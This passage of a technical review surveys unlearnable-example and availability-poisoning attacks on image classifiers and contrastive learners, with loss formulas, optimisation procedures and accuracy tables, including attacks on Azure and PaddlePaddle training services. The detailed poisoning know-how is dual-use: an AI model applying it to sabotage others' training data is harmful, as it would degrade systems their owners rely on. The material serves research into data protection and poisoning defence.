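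The results on the ImageNet subset suggest that wrong labels were not the only reason the other attacks failed. The surrogate had learned to classify those classes, so most of its guesses should have been correct. Yet ResNet-18 kept 74.69% accuracy with synthetic patches, whereas Yu and colleagues, using true labels, had reduced it to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Patch size could explain part of the gap. In *Segue*, a paper on protecting photographs of faces, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested synthetic patches on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 64.00% with patches eight pixels wide, which suit tiny images, and 28.50% with patches 56 pixels wide. Adding large patches to the same ten clusters would show how much of the effect comes from the grouping and how much from the optimised patterns.

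### A smaller budget and another dataset

The budget in these experiments was 16/255, twice the usual amount, so the results are not comparable with those for 8/255 noise.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, retested the attack with a smaller budget of 8/255. They also computed the cluster patterns on ImageNet and added them to other datasets, using CLIP to assign each new image to a cluster. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 43.68% to 13.79% on Pets, but only from 84.47% to 62.34% on Flowers and from 65.45% to 47.84% on Food. The attack is weaker here than in the original tests with CLIP, though the change of dataset may explain this as much as the smaller budget does.

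They then merged each dataset's labels into 20 classes, again by the similarity of their names, and compared the cluster-based perturbations with Transferable Unlearnable Examples, the label-guided attack of Ren and colleagues. With ResNet-18 as the victim, the cluster-based perturbations lowered accuracy more on Pets (to 19.51%, against 23.27%) but less on Flowers (62.34% against 53.30%) and Food (43.67% against 33.01%). With VGG-16 or a vision transformer, they lowered accuracy more on all five datasets. Avoiding labels therefore gave no consistent advantage after relabeling, at least when the new classes were unions of old ones.

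### Azure and PaddlePaddle

*Unlearnable Clusters* also uploaded perturbed Cars images to Microsoft's Azure and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, two commercial services that train classifiers for customers. The attacker chose the fastest training option but knew nothing else about the networks or training settings. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Azure | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|
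| Clean | 48.45 | 83.74 |
| Five label-guided attacks, guessed labels | 39.47–44.06 | 41.88–47.59 |
| Clusters, ImageNet surrogate | 36.40 | 30.96 |
| Clusters, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 26.97 | 25.79 |
| Clusters, CLIP with a vision transformer | 22.47 | 11.49 |

The best version cut Azure's accuracy by about half and PaddlePaddle's by about six-sevenths. Both classifiers stayed above chance, which is about 0.5% for the 196 car models. The guessed labels were of some use here, since the label-guided attacks also removed almost half of PaddlePaddle's accuracy.

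Tests of this kind are rare. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rate dozens of unlearnable-example methods by the evidence behind them in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*. Among the methods aimed at classifiers, they credit only *Unlearnable Clusters* with an evaluation on systems outside its developers' control. They also rate it as non-adaptive, meaning its tests did not include countermeasures designed to defeat it, although it withstood some common image alterations.

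### Pseudo-labels and Segue

An attacker can also guess the labels and then run an ordinary label-guided attack on the guesses. Segue does this for photographs of faces. It uses the true identities if the owner knows them. Otherwise, a network trained on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, computes a representation of each photograph, and K-means sorts these representations into $K$ groups, one for each person. Each photograph's group number is its pseudo-label $\hat y$.

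Segue's generator receives the photograph together with $\hat y$, written as 16 binary digits, which is enough for 65,536 people. Training alternates between a ResNet-18 surrogate $f$ and the generator $G$. Both learn to lower

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+G(x,\hat y)),\,\hat y\big),$$

and the generator also has a small penalty on the size of its noise. This is error-minimising noise produced by a network instead of by gradient steps on each image. Because the generator sees the photograph, the noise differs from one photograph to the next, unlike the shared patterns of *Unlearnable Clusters*. The trained generator can also perturb new photographs without further optimisation. It took 2.2 seconds for a dataset of ten people, while the original error-minimising method took about 2,100 seconds.

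With a budget of 8/255, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.00% to 10.50% for ten people and from 80.60% to 2.50% for 50, both close to chance. A generator trained on ten people also worked on ten others, with the victim model's accuracy at 11.50%. When the same generator perturbed the photographs of 50 people, accuracy was 13.50%, well above the 2% expected by chance. The tests are small, with only 200 photographs for each set of ten people, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they used true labels or pseudo-labels to produce these figures.

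They say that clustering errors do not affect how well the noise transfers to other datasets and networks as long as more than 80% of the pseudo-labels are correct. But in their own comparison, true labels gave much better transfer than pseudo-labels. These statements could both be true if fewer than 80% of the pseudo-labels in that comparison were correct, but they do not report the figure, so the 80% threshold has little support. It would also be hard to meet on ordinary photographs, judging by how mixed some of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 groups were.

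### When a pseudo-label is only a noisy label

Segue's pseudo-labels are estimates of the labels the victim will use. The owner must know the number of people, which is information about the victim's classes, and every clustering error produces a wrong label. The attack is label-free in that nobody reads the identities, but like error-minimisation, it depends on its pseudo-labels agreeing with the victim's labels.

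This is a sensible assumption for faces, because nearly everyone who trains a face-recognition system will label the photographs by person, which gives the clustering one obvious set of groups to find. A victim who wants to estimate age or recognise expressions would label the same photographs differently, and correct identities would then be of limited use to the attacker. A general collection of photographs may have no obvious set of classes to estimate.

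The ten clusters of *Unlearnable Clusters* are too few to be estimates of 37 breeds or 397 scenes. They only have to group images that the victim is likely to treat alike, so the attack also depends on the victim's labels, though less closely than Segue does. If there were as many clusters as classes, with the same boundaries, the two designs would group the images identically. They would still compute the noise differently, because Segue makes each image easier to recognise as its pseudo-class while *Unlearnable Clusters* moves it towards another cluster.

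Using pseudo-labels doesn't by itself make an attack robust to relabelling. The label-guided attacks that did poorly compared with *Unlearnable Clusters* also used pseudo-labels, taken from an ImageNet network's predictions.

### Successors to clustering

Chen and colleagues object that K-means is unstable, because its results depend on the starting centres and the number of clusters, and that using a separate generator for each cluster takes a lot of computation. The first objection applies less to *Unlearnable Clusters*, whose results on Pets hardly changed between 10 and 40 clusters. Their One-for-All generator replaces the clusters with short text descriptions. CLIP compares an image with many descriptions, and the generator learns to move the image away from the five closest and towards the least similar. A description works much like a pseudo-label, but nobody has to choose the number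 of groups. In the test with merged labels, ResNet-18 scored 7.24% on Pets with this method, compared with 19.51% with the clusters.

*T2UE* (2025) uses text more directly and targets models that learn from images paired with captions. It generates the noise from a description of the image, so the attacker needs no class label, and an owner can obtain noise without handing over a private photograph. Someone still has to describe what the image shows.

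Another design from 2025 returned to class labels. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, train a generator on a labelled source dataset. Let $S_{i,k}$ be the similarity between an encoding of the noise on image $i$ and an encoding of the name of class $k$. One part of their loss for each image is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_k\exp(S_{i,k})},$$

which is small when the noise resembles the name of the image's own class more than any other. They also train on artificially altered images, so that the generator does not become tied to the style of one dataset. Once trained, it needs only an image. Victims scored at chance level on the source dataset and on other datasets with different classes. The generator probably gives similar images similar noise even when it has never seen their class, which would make it a learned form of grouping. Li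 and colleagues thus use labels to learn the grouping and can then apply it to unlabelled images, as DeepConfuse could.

*MUGEN* (2026), a paper on unlearnable graph data, points out that One-for-All and this generator both rely on text descriptions of concepts or classes during optimisation. Both therefore depend on human categories. So does the CLIP version of *Unlearnable Clusters*, though there the text influences only the surrogate's earlier training.

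All these tests assume that the victim trains on the images to recognise or describe what they show. *Unlearnable Clusters* left other uses, such as object detection, to future work. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by training a generator against several vision tasks, each with its own surrogate. In each round, the method simulates an update that lowers the loss on one task, checks whether the updated generator also lowers the loss on a different task, and uses the result to correct the real update. Synthetic patches and CUDA, which are not trained this way, did not consistently reduce performance across tasks in the paper's tests. An image can have many annotations besides its class, and noise that predicts the class does not necessarily predict the others.

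## Attacking contrastive learning, and whether such noise harms supervised training

Some label-free attacks target models trained with contrastive learning. They compute noise that lowers a contrastive loss, which doesn't use labels, so the attacker needs neither true labels nor clusters to replace them. He et al., who introduced the approach in 2022, say that their noise also defeats ordinary supervised training, but the label-free version has barely harmed supervised classifiers in nearly every later test.

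### Label-guided noise against contrastive victims

Noise designed to attack supervised training does little against contrastive learning. Ren and colleagues found that error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 lowered a supervised ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.79% to 14.74%. When the victim used SimCLR and then a linear probe, the same noise lowered accuracy only from 90.04% to 89.79%, and synthetic patches lowered it to 88.93%. Wang and colleagues (2024) ran SimCLR on ten other sets of perturbed images, including ones made with DeepConfuse, NTGA, autoregressive noise and the One-Pixel Shortcut, and accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 90.6%. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2024) names CUDA as the most robust attack across supervised and self-supervised training, which includes contrastive learning, but still calls its effect on self-supervised victims inadequate.

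Error-maximising noise is an exception, and its measured effect varies between papers. SimCLR kept 81.5% accuracy in tests by He and colleagues but only 48.4% in tests by Wang and colleagues, who used the class-targeted version. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) measured 60.29% with that version in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the linear probe is trained. He and colleagues fit this final classifier to clean images, while Wang and colleagues fit it to perturbed ones. A classifier fitted to perturbed images learns boundaries that suit their representations, so clean images may fall on the wrong side. A classifier fitted to clean images can use whatever the network has learned about their content. Wang and colleagues compared the two procedures and found that fitting to clean images partly undoes the damage from error-maximising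 noise. They consider perturbed images the fairer test, because someone who scrapes protected data has no clean copies. This assumption is reasonable if the owner perturbs everything before release, though a victim may have some labelled photographs from elsewhere.

### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR and MoCo, two common contrastive methods, use a loss called InfoNCE. The victim takes a batch of $B$ images and makes two randomly altered views of each, which gives $2B$ views. Let $z_i$ be the network's representation of view $i$, and $z_i^+$ its representation of the other view of the same image. The loss for view $i$ is

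$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is a measure of similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between two representations. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

This is the cross-entropy loss for identifying which of the other $2B-1$ views comes from the same image. In effect, every image is its own class. With the settings that He and colleagues use for SimCLR, $B=512$ and $\tau=0.5$, there are 1,023 candidates. If the network gives every view the same representation, it does no better than chance, and the loss is $\ln 1{,}023\approx6.93$. If the matching view has similarity 1 and all the others have similarity 0, the loss falls to about 4.94.

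Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference splits the loss in two:

$$\ell_i=-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)}{\tau}+\log\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big).$$

The term before the plus sign falls when the two views of an image become more similar, a property that Wang and Isola named alignment in 2020. The sum falls when the representations of different images move apart. Wang and Isola called this uniformity, because the representations then spread evenly over the space available to them. For representations $g$ scaled to length one, the usual measures are

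$$\mathcal{A}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\pi(x))-g(\pi'(x))\big\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{U}=\log\mathbb{E}\,\exp\!\big(-2\,\|g(\pi(x))-g(\pi'(x'))\|^2\big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two images drawn independently, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are random alterations. Lower values are better for both. BYOL and SimSiam, two related methods, compare only the two views of the same image and use other means to stop the network from giving every image the same representation.

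### Contrastive Poisoning

He and colleagues call their attack Contrastive Poisoning. It keeps the min-min form of error-minimising noise but replaces the cross-entropy loss with a contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big).$$

The attacker alternates between training the surrogate $f_\theta$ and revising the noise. In each round, the attacker updates the surrogate 100 times on the perturbed images, then holds it fixed and goes through 100 batches, moving the noise on each batch five steps to lower the same loss. Sample-wise noise takes 600 rounds. Class-wise noise uses shorter rounds, with 20 updates of each kind, to keep the few shared patterns from fitting the surrogate too closely at one stage of its training.

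Contrastive learning alters images much more than supervised training does. It crops and enlarges parts of them, changes their colours and sometimes turns them grey. The attacker adds noise to the original image, so the noise has to work after these alterations. He et al. therefore compute the gradient through the alterations. Multiplying a pixel's brightness by 1.2, for instance, also multiplies any noise on it by 1.2. Turning an image grey replaces the three colour values with $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. Noise that raises green by one unit and lowers red by two changes this sum by only 0.011, so it almost vanishes from the grey image. Computing the gradient through the conversion steers the noise away from such patterns.

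MoCo and BYOL need a further change. They process the two views with separate encoders, the networks that compute the representations. Only one encoder learns by gradient descent. The other, the momentum encoder, is a slowly moving average of it. After each update, MoCo keeps 99% of the momentum encoder's parameters and mixes in 1% of the main encoder's. Ordinary training sends no gradient through the momentum encoder. But the noise in the two views affects both encoders' outputs, so He and colleagues send the noise's gradient through both encoders. With sample-wise noise, this reduced the accuracy of a MoCo victim from 74.8% to 55.1% and that of a BYOL victim from 79.9% to 59.6%.

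The table gives their linear-probe accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when attacker and victim use the same method. The budget is 8/255.

| Training images | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning | 44.9 | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| Class-wise Contrastive Poisoning | 68.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 |

The right baseline for these linear-probe accuracies is an untrained network, rather than the 10% chance level that a supervised attack can reach. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a new final layer to an untrained ResNet-18 and it scored about 36%, so a SimCLR victim at 44.9% has gained little from its training. Sample-wise noise lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 63.6% to 19.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 69.3% to 48.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

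*APBench* (2023), a benchmark of availability attacks and defences, independently reproduced the main result, with accuracies of 47.25% for SimCLR and 53.78% for MoCo v2 under sample-wise noise.

He and colleagues attribute MoCo and BYOL's better resistance to their paired encoders, because the noise must make two views match across two different networks. The table suggests that the loss matters too. Sample-wise noise is stronger against SimCLR and MoCo, which use InfoNCE, while class-wise noise is slightly stronger against BYOL, and the same is true on CIFAR-100. With ten equally common classes, a pattern shared by a whole class only narrows InfoNCE's 1,023 candidates to about 100, so it can't identify a single image. BYOL doesn't compare an image with others, so a shared pattern may work just as well against it as an individual one.

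### Transfer to other victims

An attacker usually doesn't know which contrastive method the victim will choose. Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR transferred poorly, leaving MoCo at 82.0% accuracy and BYOL at 85.4%. Sample-wise noise made with MoCo transferred better, reducing SimCLR to 54.9% and BYOL to 71.1%. Class-wise noise made with BYOL transferred best, with accuracy between 56.9% and 61.8% for every method. He and colleagues recommend it when the victim's method is unknown, though making it requires labels.

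The victim's network architecture matters less. SimCLR victims with five different architectures scored between 35.1% (VGG-19) and 49.1% (ResNet-50) when trained on sample-wise noise generated with a ResNet-18.

The damage also carries over to other tasks. He and colleagues trained a network with SimCLR on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, then fitted linear classifiers to clean images from other datasets. Accuracy on STL-10, another ten-class dataset, was 43.1%, compared with 78.2% after clean training. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.7%, compared with 47.2%. Label-free noise may have an advantage here because it interferes with the general representation and isn't tied to one list of classes.

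Mixing in clean images weakens the attack, but the perturbed images can still do harm. When 90% of the CIFAR-10 images carried sample-wise noise, SimCLR reached 59.1% accuracy. Trained on only the clean 10%, it reached 70.6%, so the victim would have done better to discard the perturbed images. With half the images perturbed, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

He and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on four GPUs to generate the noise for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues needed 48 hours on one GPU for the SimCLR-based version.

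### Noise that identifies images instead of classes

He et al. report that noise made for SimCLR, unlike error-minimising noise, is not linearly separable. This claim must refer to sample-wise noise, since the ten fixed patterns of class-wise noise are easy to separate whatever loss produced them.

The loss explains the difference. Cross-entropy falls when the noise on a picture of a dog helps the network classify it as a dog, and the same pattern can do this for every dog. InfoNCE falls when the noise helps the network match two views of the same picture, so the useful pattern is one that distinguishes that picture from others and survives cropping and recolouring. Sharing a pattern would make two dogs harder to tell apart, and InfoNCE treats two dogs as different just as it does a dog and a ship, so nothing in the loss makes the noise on the two dogs similar.

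Measurements during training support this account. He et al. tracked alignment and uniformity while SimCLR trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Alignment became almost perfect on those images because the network had learned to match views by their noise. The distance between two views of a perturbed image was always close to zero, while for a clean image it could be as large as one. They first observed this gap with class-wise noise, then found an even larger one with sample-wise noise.

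Wang and colleagues measured alignment and uniformity on clean images and subtracted the values for perturbed ones. For error-minimising noise, which hardly affected SimCLR, the gaps were 0.05 in alignment and 0.03 in uniformity. For Contrastive Poisoning they were 0.55 and 0.87, and SimCLR's accuracy was 38.7%. Across the 16 attacks they compared, SimCLR's accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap.

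The evidence on linear separability is weaker because it consists mainly of t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. Points that look mixed in the plot may still be separable in the original space. Training supervised classifiers on the noise is a more direct test of whether it contains a usable pattern for each class.

### Supervised victims

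He and colleagues trained supervised ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 images with contrastive noise from SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, and the models scored 10.2%, 10.0% and 10.1% respectively. They conclude that a victim cannot avoid the attack by labelling all the perturbed images and using supervised training, and that theirs is the strongest indiscriminate attack.

All three figures are for class-wise noise, and He and colleagues attribute the effect to that structure, which links each label to a pattern. They concede that this version requires labels, but add that earlier attacks did too. The comparison with those attacks is fair, but the result provides no evidence about label-free noise. The contrastive loss may also have contributed little, since class-wise random noise, which is not optimized against any loss, can bring a ResNet-18 close to chance accuracy.

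Three later papers trained supervised victims on the sample-wise version. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Test by | Method used to make the noise | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | SimCLR | 93.79 | 92.86 |
| Ren and colleagues | MoCo | 93.79 | 92.62 |
| Ren and colleagues | SimSiam | 93.79 | 93.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | SimCLR | 94.59 | 93.44 |
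| Wang and colleagues | SimCLR | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | MoCo | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | BYOL | 95.5 | 11.0 |

Six of the seven results show a loss of about one percentage point or less, whereas plain random noise caused a loss of four points in Fowl and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found losses of between two and three points.

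The 11.0% for BYOL is hard to explain. On CIFAR-100, the same method only lowered the supervised victim's accuracy from 77.4% to 74.7%. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the 11.0%, and elsewhere they say that Contrastive Poisoning has no effect on supervised learning. Class-wise noise from BYOL gave He and colleagues almost the same accuracy, 10.1%, so the class-wise and sample-wise versions could have been mixed up, although Wang and colleagues say they focus on sample-wise attacks. Unless someone repeats the result, it is weak evidence that label-free contrastive noise can defeat a supervised classifier.

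Other ways of using labels also overcome the noise. When Liu and colleagues used supervised contrastive learning, in which the labels decide which images should have similar representations, the victim model reached 93.83% accuracy. A vision transformer with a newly fitted linear classifier reached 96.73%, compared with 97.36% on clean images.

### Transferable Unlearnable Examples

If contrastive noise lacks a common pattern for each class, the attacker can add one by bringing the labels back. Ren and colleagues do this with an extra term in the loss. Let $c_k$ be the average noise on the images of class $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the average distance of that class's noise from $c_k$. For $M$ classes, the term is

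$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}\frac{\sigma_j+\sigma_k}{\|c_j-c_k\|}.$$

It is small when the noise within each class is similar and the class averages are far apart. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S\big(\{\delta_i,y_i\}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The surrogate itself still trains without labels, because $\mathcal{L}_S$ depends only on the noise and the labels.

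Ren and colleagues' own results show the benefits and drawbacks of adding the term. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, and the contrastive victim uses the same method as the attacker.

| Method | Supervised victim, no label term | Supervised victim, with label term | Contrastive victim, no label term | Contrastive victim, with label term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.86 | 10.67 | 47.78 | 52.38 |
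| MoCo | 92.62 | 10.06 | 44.24 | 63.38 |
| SimSiam | 93.50 | 10.03 | 30.43 | 35.57 |

Adding labels to the contrastive attack reduces supervised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. Accuracy under contrastive learning rises by 5 to 19 points, presumably because the two kinds of pattern share one perturbation budget. *APBench* found a similar increase, with SimCLR at 57.10% and MoCo v2 at 66.73%, about 10 and 13 points higher than with purely contrastive noise.

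The class patterns work independently of the images they came from. The supervised victim scored 10.16% when Ren and colleagues exchanged the SimCLR-based noise between images of the same class, and 10.90% when they exchanged it between classes. They also moved the noise from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, where the victim scored 9.77%. For a dataset with more classes, they created further patterns by mixing the patterns of two existing classes.

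The noise doesn't transfer reliably between contrastive methods. In tests by Wang and colleagues, BYOL still reached 79.5% accuracy against the SimCLR-based version, and even SimSiam reached 81.8% against the SimSiam-based version. The SimSiam result conflicts with the 35.57% that Ren and colleagues report. Supervised contrastive learning also resists the noise, reaching 84.22% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

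### Transferable Poisoning

Liu and colleagues combine Contrastive Poisoning with class-targeted error-maximising noise. Their method, Transferable Poisoning, uses two surrogates. One is an ordinary classifier $f_{\mathrm{pre}}$ that the attacker trains on the clean, labelled images and then leaves fixed. The other, $f_\theta$, learns contrastively from the perturbed images. The procedure alternates between lowering

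$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i+1\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big),$$

where $y_i+1$ is the next class on the list. In each of 250 rounds on CIFAR-10, the noise on every image moves one step towards the wrong class. The contrastive surrogate then trains for one pass through the data, and the noise moves five steps to lower the contrastive loss.

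The noise reduced accuracy to 8.98% for a supervised ResNet-18 and 28.39% for SimCLR. It also worked on methods not used to make it, reducing supervised contrastive learning to 30.85% and FixMatch to 32.60%. FixMatch is a semi-supervised method that learns from a small labelled set and from its own confident guesses about the other images. Liu and colleagues judge each attack by the highest accuracy a victim can get with any of their five learning methods. That accuracy was 32.60% with Transferable Poisoning, 60.29% with class-targeted error-maximising noise alone, 84.22% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples and 94.81% with Contrastive Poisoning.

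Simply adding the two kinds of noise is less effective. Liu and colleagues generated each at full strength, added them and cut the sum back to the budget. The supervised victim's accuracy was then 10.78% and SimCLR's was 40.69%, but FixMatch's was 94.72%.

They explain the advantage by spatial frequency, or how quickly a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Error-minimising noise is mostly smooth, while contrastive and class-targeted noise both consist mainly of fine detail, so the latter two should interfere less with each other. This explanation is based on a comparison of pictures and frequency plots, but one experiment supports it. When error-minimising noise replaced class-targeted noise, the supervised victim still reached 51.44% accuracy, and FixMatch reached 94.66%.

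Another of their experiments shows that using labels in the poisoning loss does not guarantee that the poison works on supervised victims. They ran Contrastive Poisoning with the supervised contrastive loss, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together. A victim trained with that loss scored 38.76%, but an ordinary supervised victim scored 87.42%. MI-UE also pulls the representations of a class together, yet it defeats supervised victims, so some other part of the procedure must explain the difference. It may be the strong alterations that contrastive training applies to the images.

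### Strong augmentations in supervised surrogates

Wang and colleagues avoid the contrastive loss. When they trained a supervised ResNet-18 with the strong random alterations, or augmentations, used in contrastive learning, the contrastive loss (InfoNCE) fell along with the cross-entropy loss. This is plausible because a network that classifies every altered view of a dog as "dog" has to give those views similar representations. Supervised training therefore improves alignment, and it also separates images of different classes, though not images of the same class. For a simplified model with a squared-error loss, Wang and colleagues prove that a small supervised loss bounds the contrastive loss with high probability. They acknowledge that the bound is loose because supervised training provides little information about how different images compare.

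They apply the idea to both kinds of supervised noise. Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE) minimise

$$\min_\delta\;\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\pi(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

which is ordinary error-minimisation except that $\pi$ is a strong random augmentation. Augmented Adversarial Poisoning (AAP) first trains a surrogate $f^*$ on augmented clean images, then computes

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f^*(\pi(x+\delta)),\,y+1\big)\quad\text{or}\quad \max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f^*(\pi(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

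for the class-targeted and untargeted versions. Labels enter every one of these losses.

AUE's effectiveness depends heavily on the strength of the augmentations. SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.5% at strength zero and 52.4% at the chosen strength of 0.6. Greying alone caused most of this drop, lowering accuracy to 58.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that greying removes smooth colour patterns, forcing the noise into fine detail, which fits Liu and colleagues' observation about frequency.

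Their comparison on CIFAR-10 covers all the hybrids. The figures are the percentage accuracies of linear probes fitted to perturbed images, and the hours are for one GPU.

| Attack | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 | – |
| Contrastive Poisoning, from SimCLR | 94.5 | 38.7 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 29.2 | 48 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples, from MoCo | 10.1 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 8.5 |
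| Transferable Poisoning | 14.8 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 30.7 | 16 |
| AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 2.7 |
| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 2.2 |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 2.2 |

Contrastive Poisoning is the only method that uses no labels and the only one that does not harm the supervised victim. It is also the slowest, because contrastive training needs large batches and many passes through the data. Transferable Poisoning does worse here than in Liu and colleagues' tests, mainly because it works less well against BYOL, which they did not try. The MoCo figures also differ, at 54.1% here and 28.05% in their paper.

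Of the two new attacks, AUE works better on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced supervised accuracy from 77.8% to 5.1%, and none of the four contrastive methods scored above 7.5%. With class-targeted AAP, the supervised model scored 14.4% and the contrastive ones scored up to 24.8%.

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used the strong augmentations in a variant of MI-UE. It lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 52.84%, compared with 56.32% for Transferable Unlearnable Examples. This is about as strong as AUE in the earlier tests, but Zhu and colleagues do not report supervised accuracy for the variant.

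Wang and colleagues found that fitting the linear probe to clean images weakens AUE and AAP, but has little effect on Contrastive Poisoning and Transferable Unlearnable Examples. Networks trained on AUE or AAP images apparently still extract useful information from clean images, but the classifier on top fails. The contrastive loss damages the representation itself, so clean labelled images can't easily repair it.

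### What a label-free loss can do to a supervised classifier

*Unlearnable Clusters* harms supervised victims without using labels, so the lack of labels alone does not explain why sample-wise contrastive noise fails against them. *Unlearnable Clusters* shares each pattern across a large group of images, whereas the sample-wise noise gives each image its own. A supervised network learns what dogs look like more easily than it memorises thousands of separate patterns.

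A label-free attacker could try to combine the two designs by summing the contrastive gradients over automatically found clusters instead of over classes, as He and colleagues do. They did not test this. The shared patterns would probably have some effect on supervised training, depending on how well the clusters match the victim's classes.

If the noise has no shared patterns, it protects images only from victims who learn their representations without labels. Such a victim can recover by labelling a small part of the data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, FixMatch had labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It reached 94.81% accuracy when trained on images with contrastive noise, compared with 95.08% when trained on clean ones.

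## Moving representations: pushing an image away from itself or towards another

In some attacks, the attacker takes a trained network, measures distances between its representations, and changes each image until the network represents it differently. These attacks need neither substitute labels nor a contrastive loss.

### Push and pull

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two objectives. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the network's representation of image $x$. The attacker can push each perturbed image away from its own original representation,

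$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\Phi(x_i)\big),$$

or pull it towards the representation of a chosen target image $T$,

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\Phi(T)\big).$$

The push objective needs only the image and a network, so the attacker can compute it for unlabelled images. The pull objective doesn't contain a label either, but the attacker has to choose the target $T$. If the attacker pulls one dog image towards another, its representation still resembles that of a dog. To pick a target from a different category, the attacker must know roughly what the images show, which is why Zhang and colleagues do not count this approach as label-free. Automatic grouping can supply that rough knowledge, though, as in *Unlearnable Clusters*, which moves each cluster towards a wrong centre.

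The objectives also differ in how far they determine the noise. For small perturbations, $\Phi(x+\delta)\approx\Phi(x)+J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the representation responds to each pixel. With squared distance, the push objective becomes

$$\|J\delta\|^2,$$

which has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Its gradient is zero when there is no noise, so the attacker has to start from random noise, and this starting point decides which way the image moves. Two nearly identical pictures of a dog can end up with nearly opposite noise.

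The pull objective becomes $\|\Phi(x)+J\delta-\Phi(T)\|^2$. Starting from $\delta=0$, gradient descent first moves in the direction $J^{\top}(\Phi(T)-\Phi(x))$, which is similar for similar images with the same target. A shared target therefore tends to produce noise that recurs across a group of images, and a classifier can learn this noise as a shortcut, whereas nothing in the push objective encourages noise to recur.

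### Feature collision in targeted poisoning

The pull objective comes from targeted poisoning, where Shafahi and colleagues used it to make a network misclassify one chosen test image $t$. They start from an image $b$ of another class and compute the poison image

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the representation. The first term makes the poison collide with the target in the network's representation space. The second keeps it looking like $b$, so that a person will still give it $b$'s label. The procedure alternates between a gradient step towards the target's representation and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to $b$. In the tests on dogs and fish, it stopped after 1,000 rounds or once the two representations were less than 3 units apart, the smallest distance between any two training images.

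The victim in those tests could retrain only the last layer, so it had to move the boundary between the classes to fit the poison's label. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, which left the target on the wrong side, and the network then misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%. The attack was easier than usual because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

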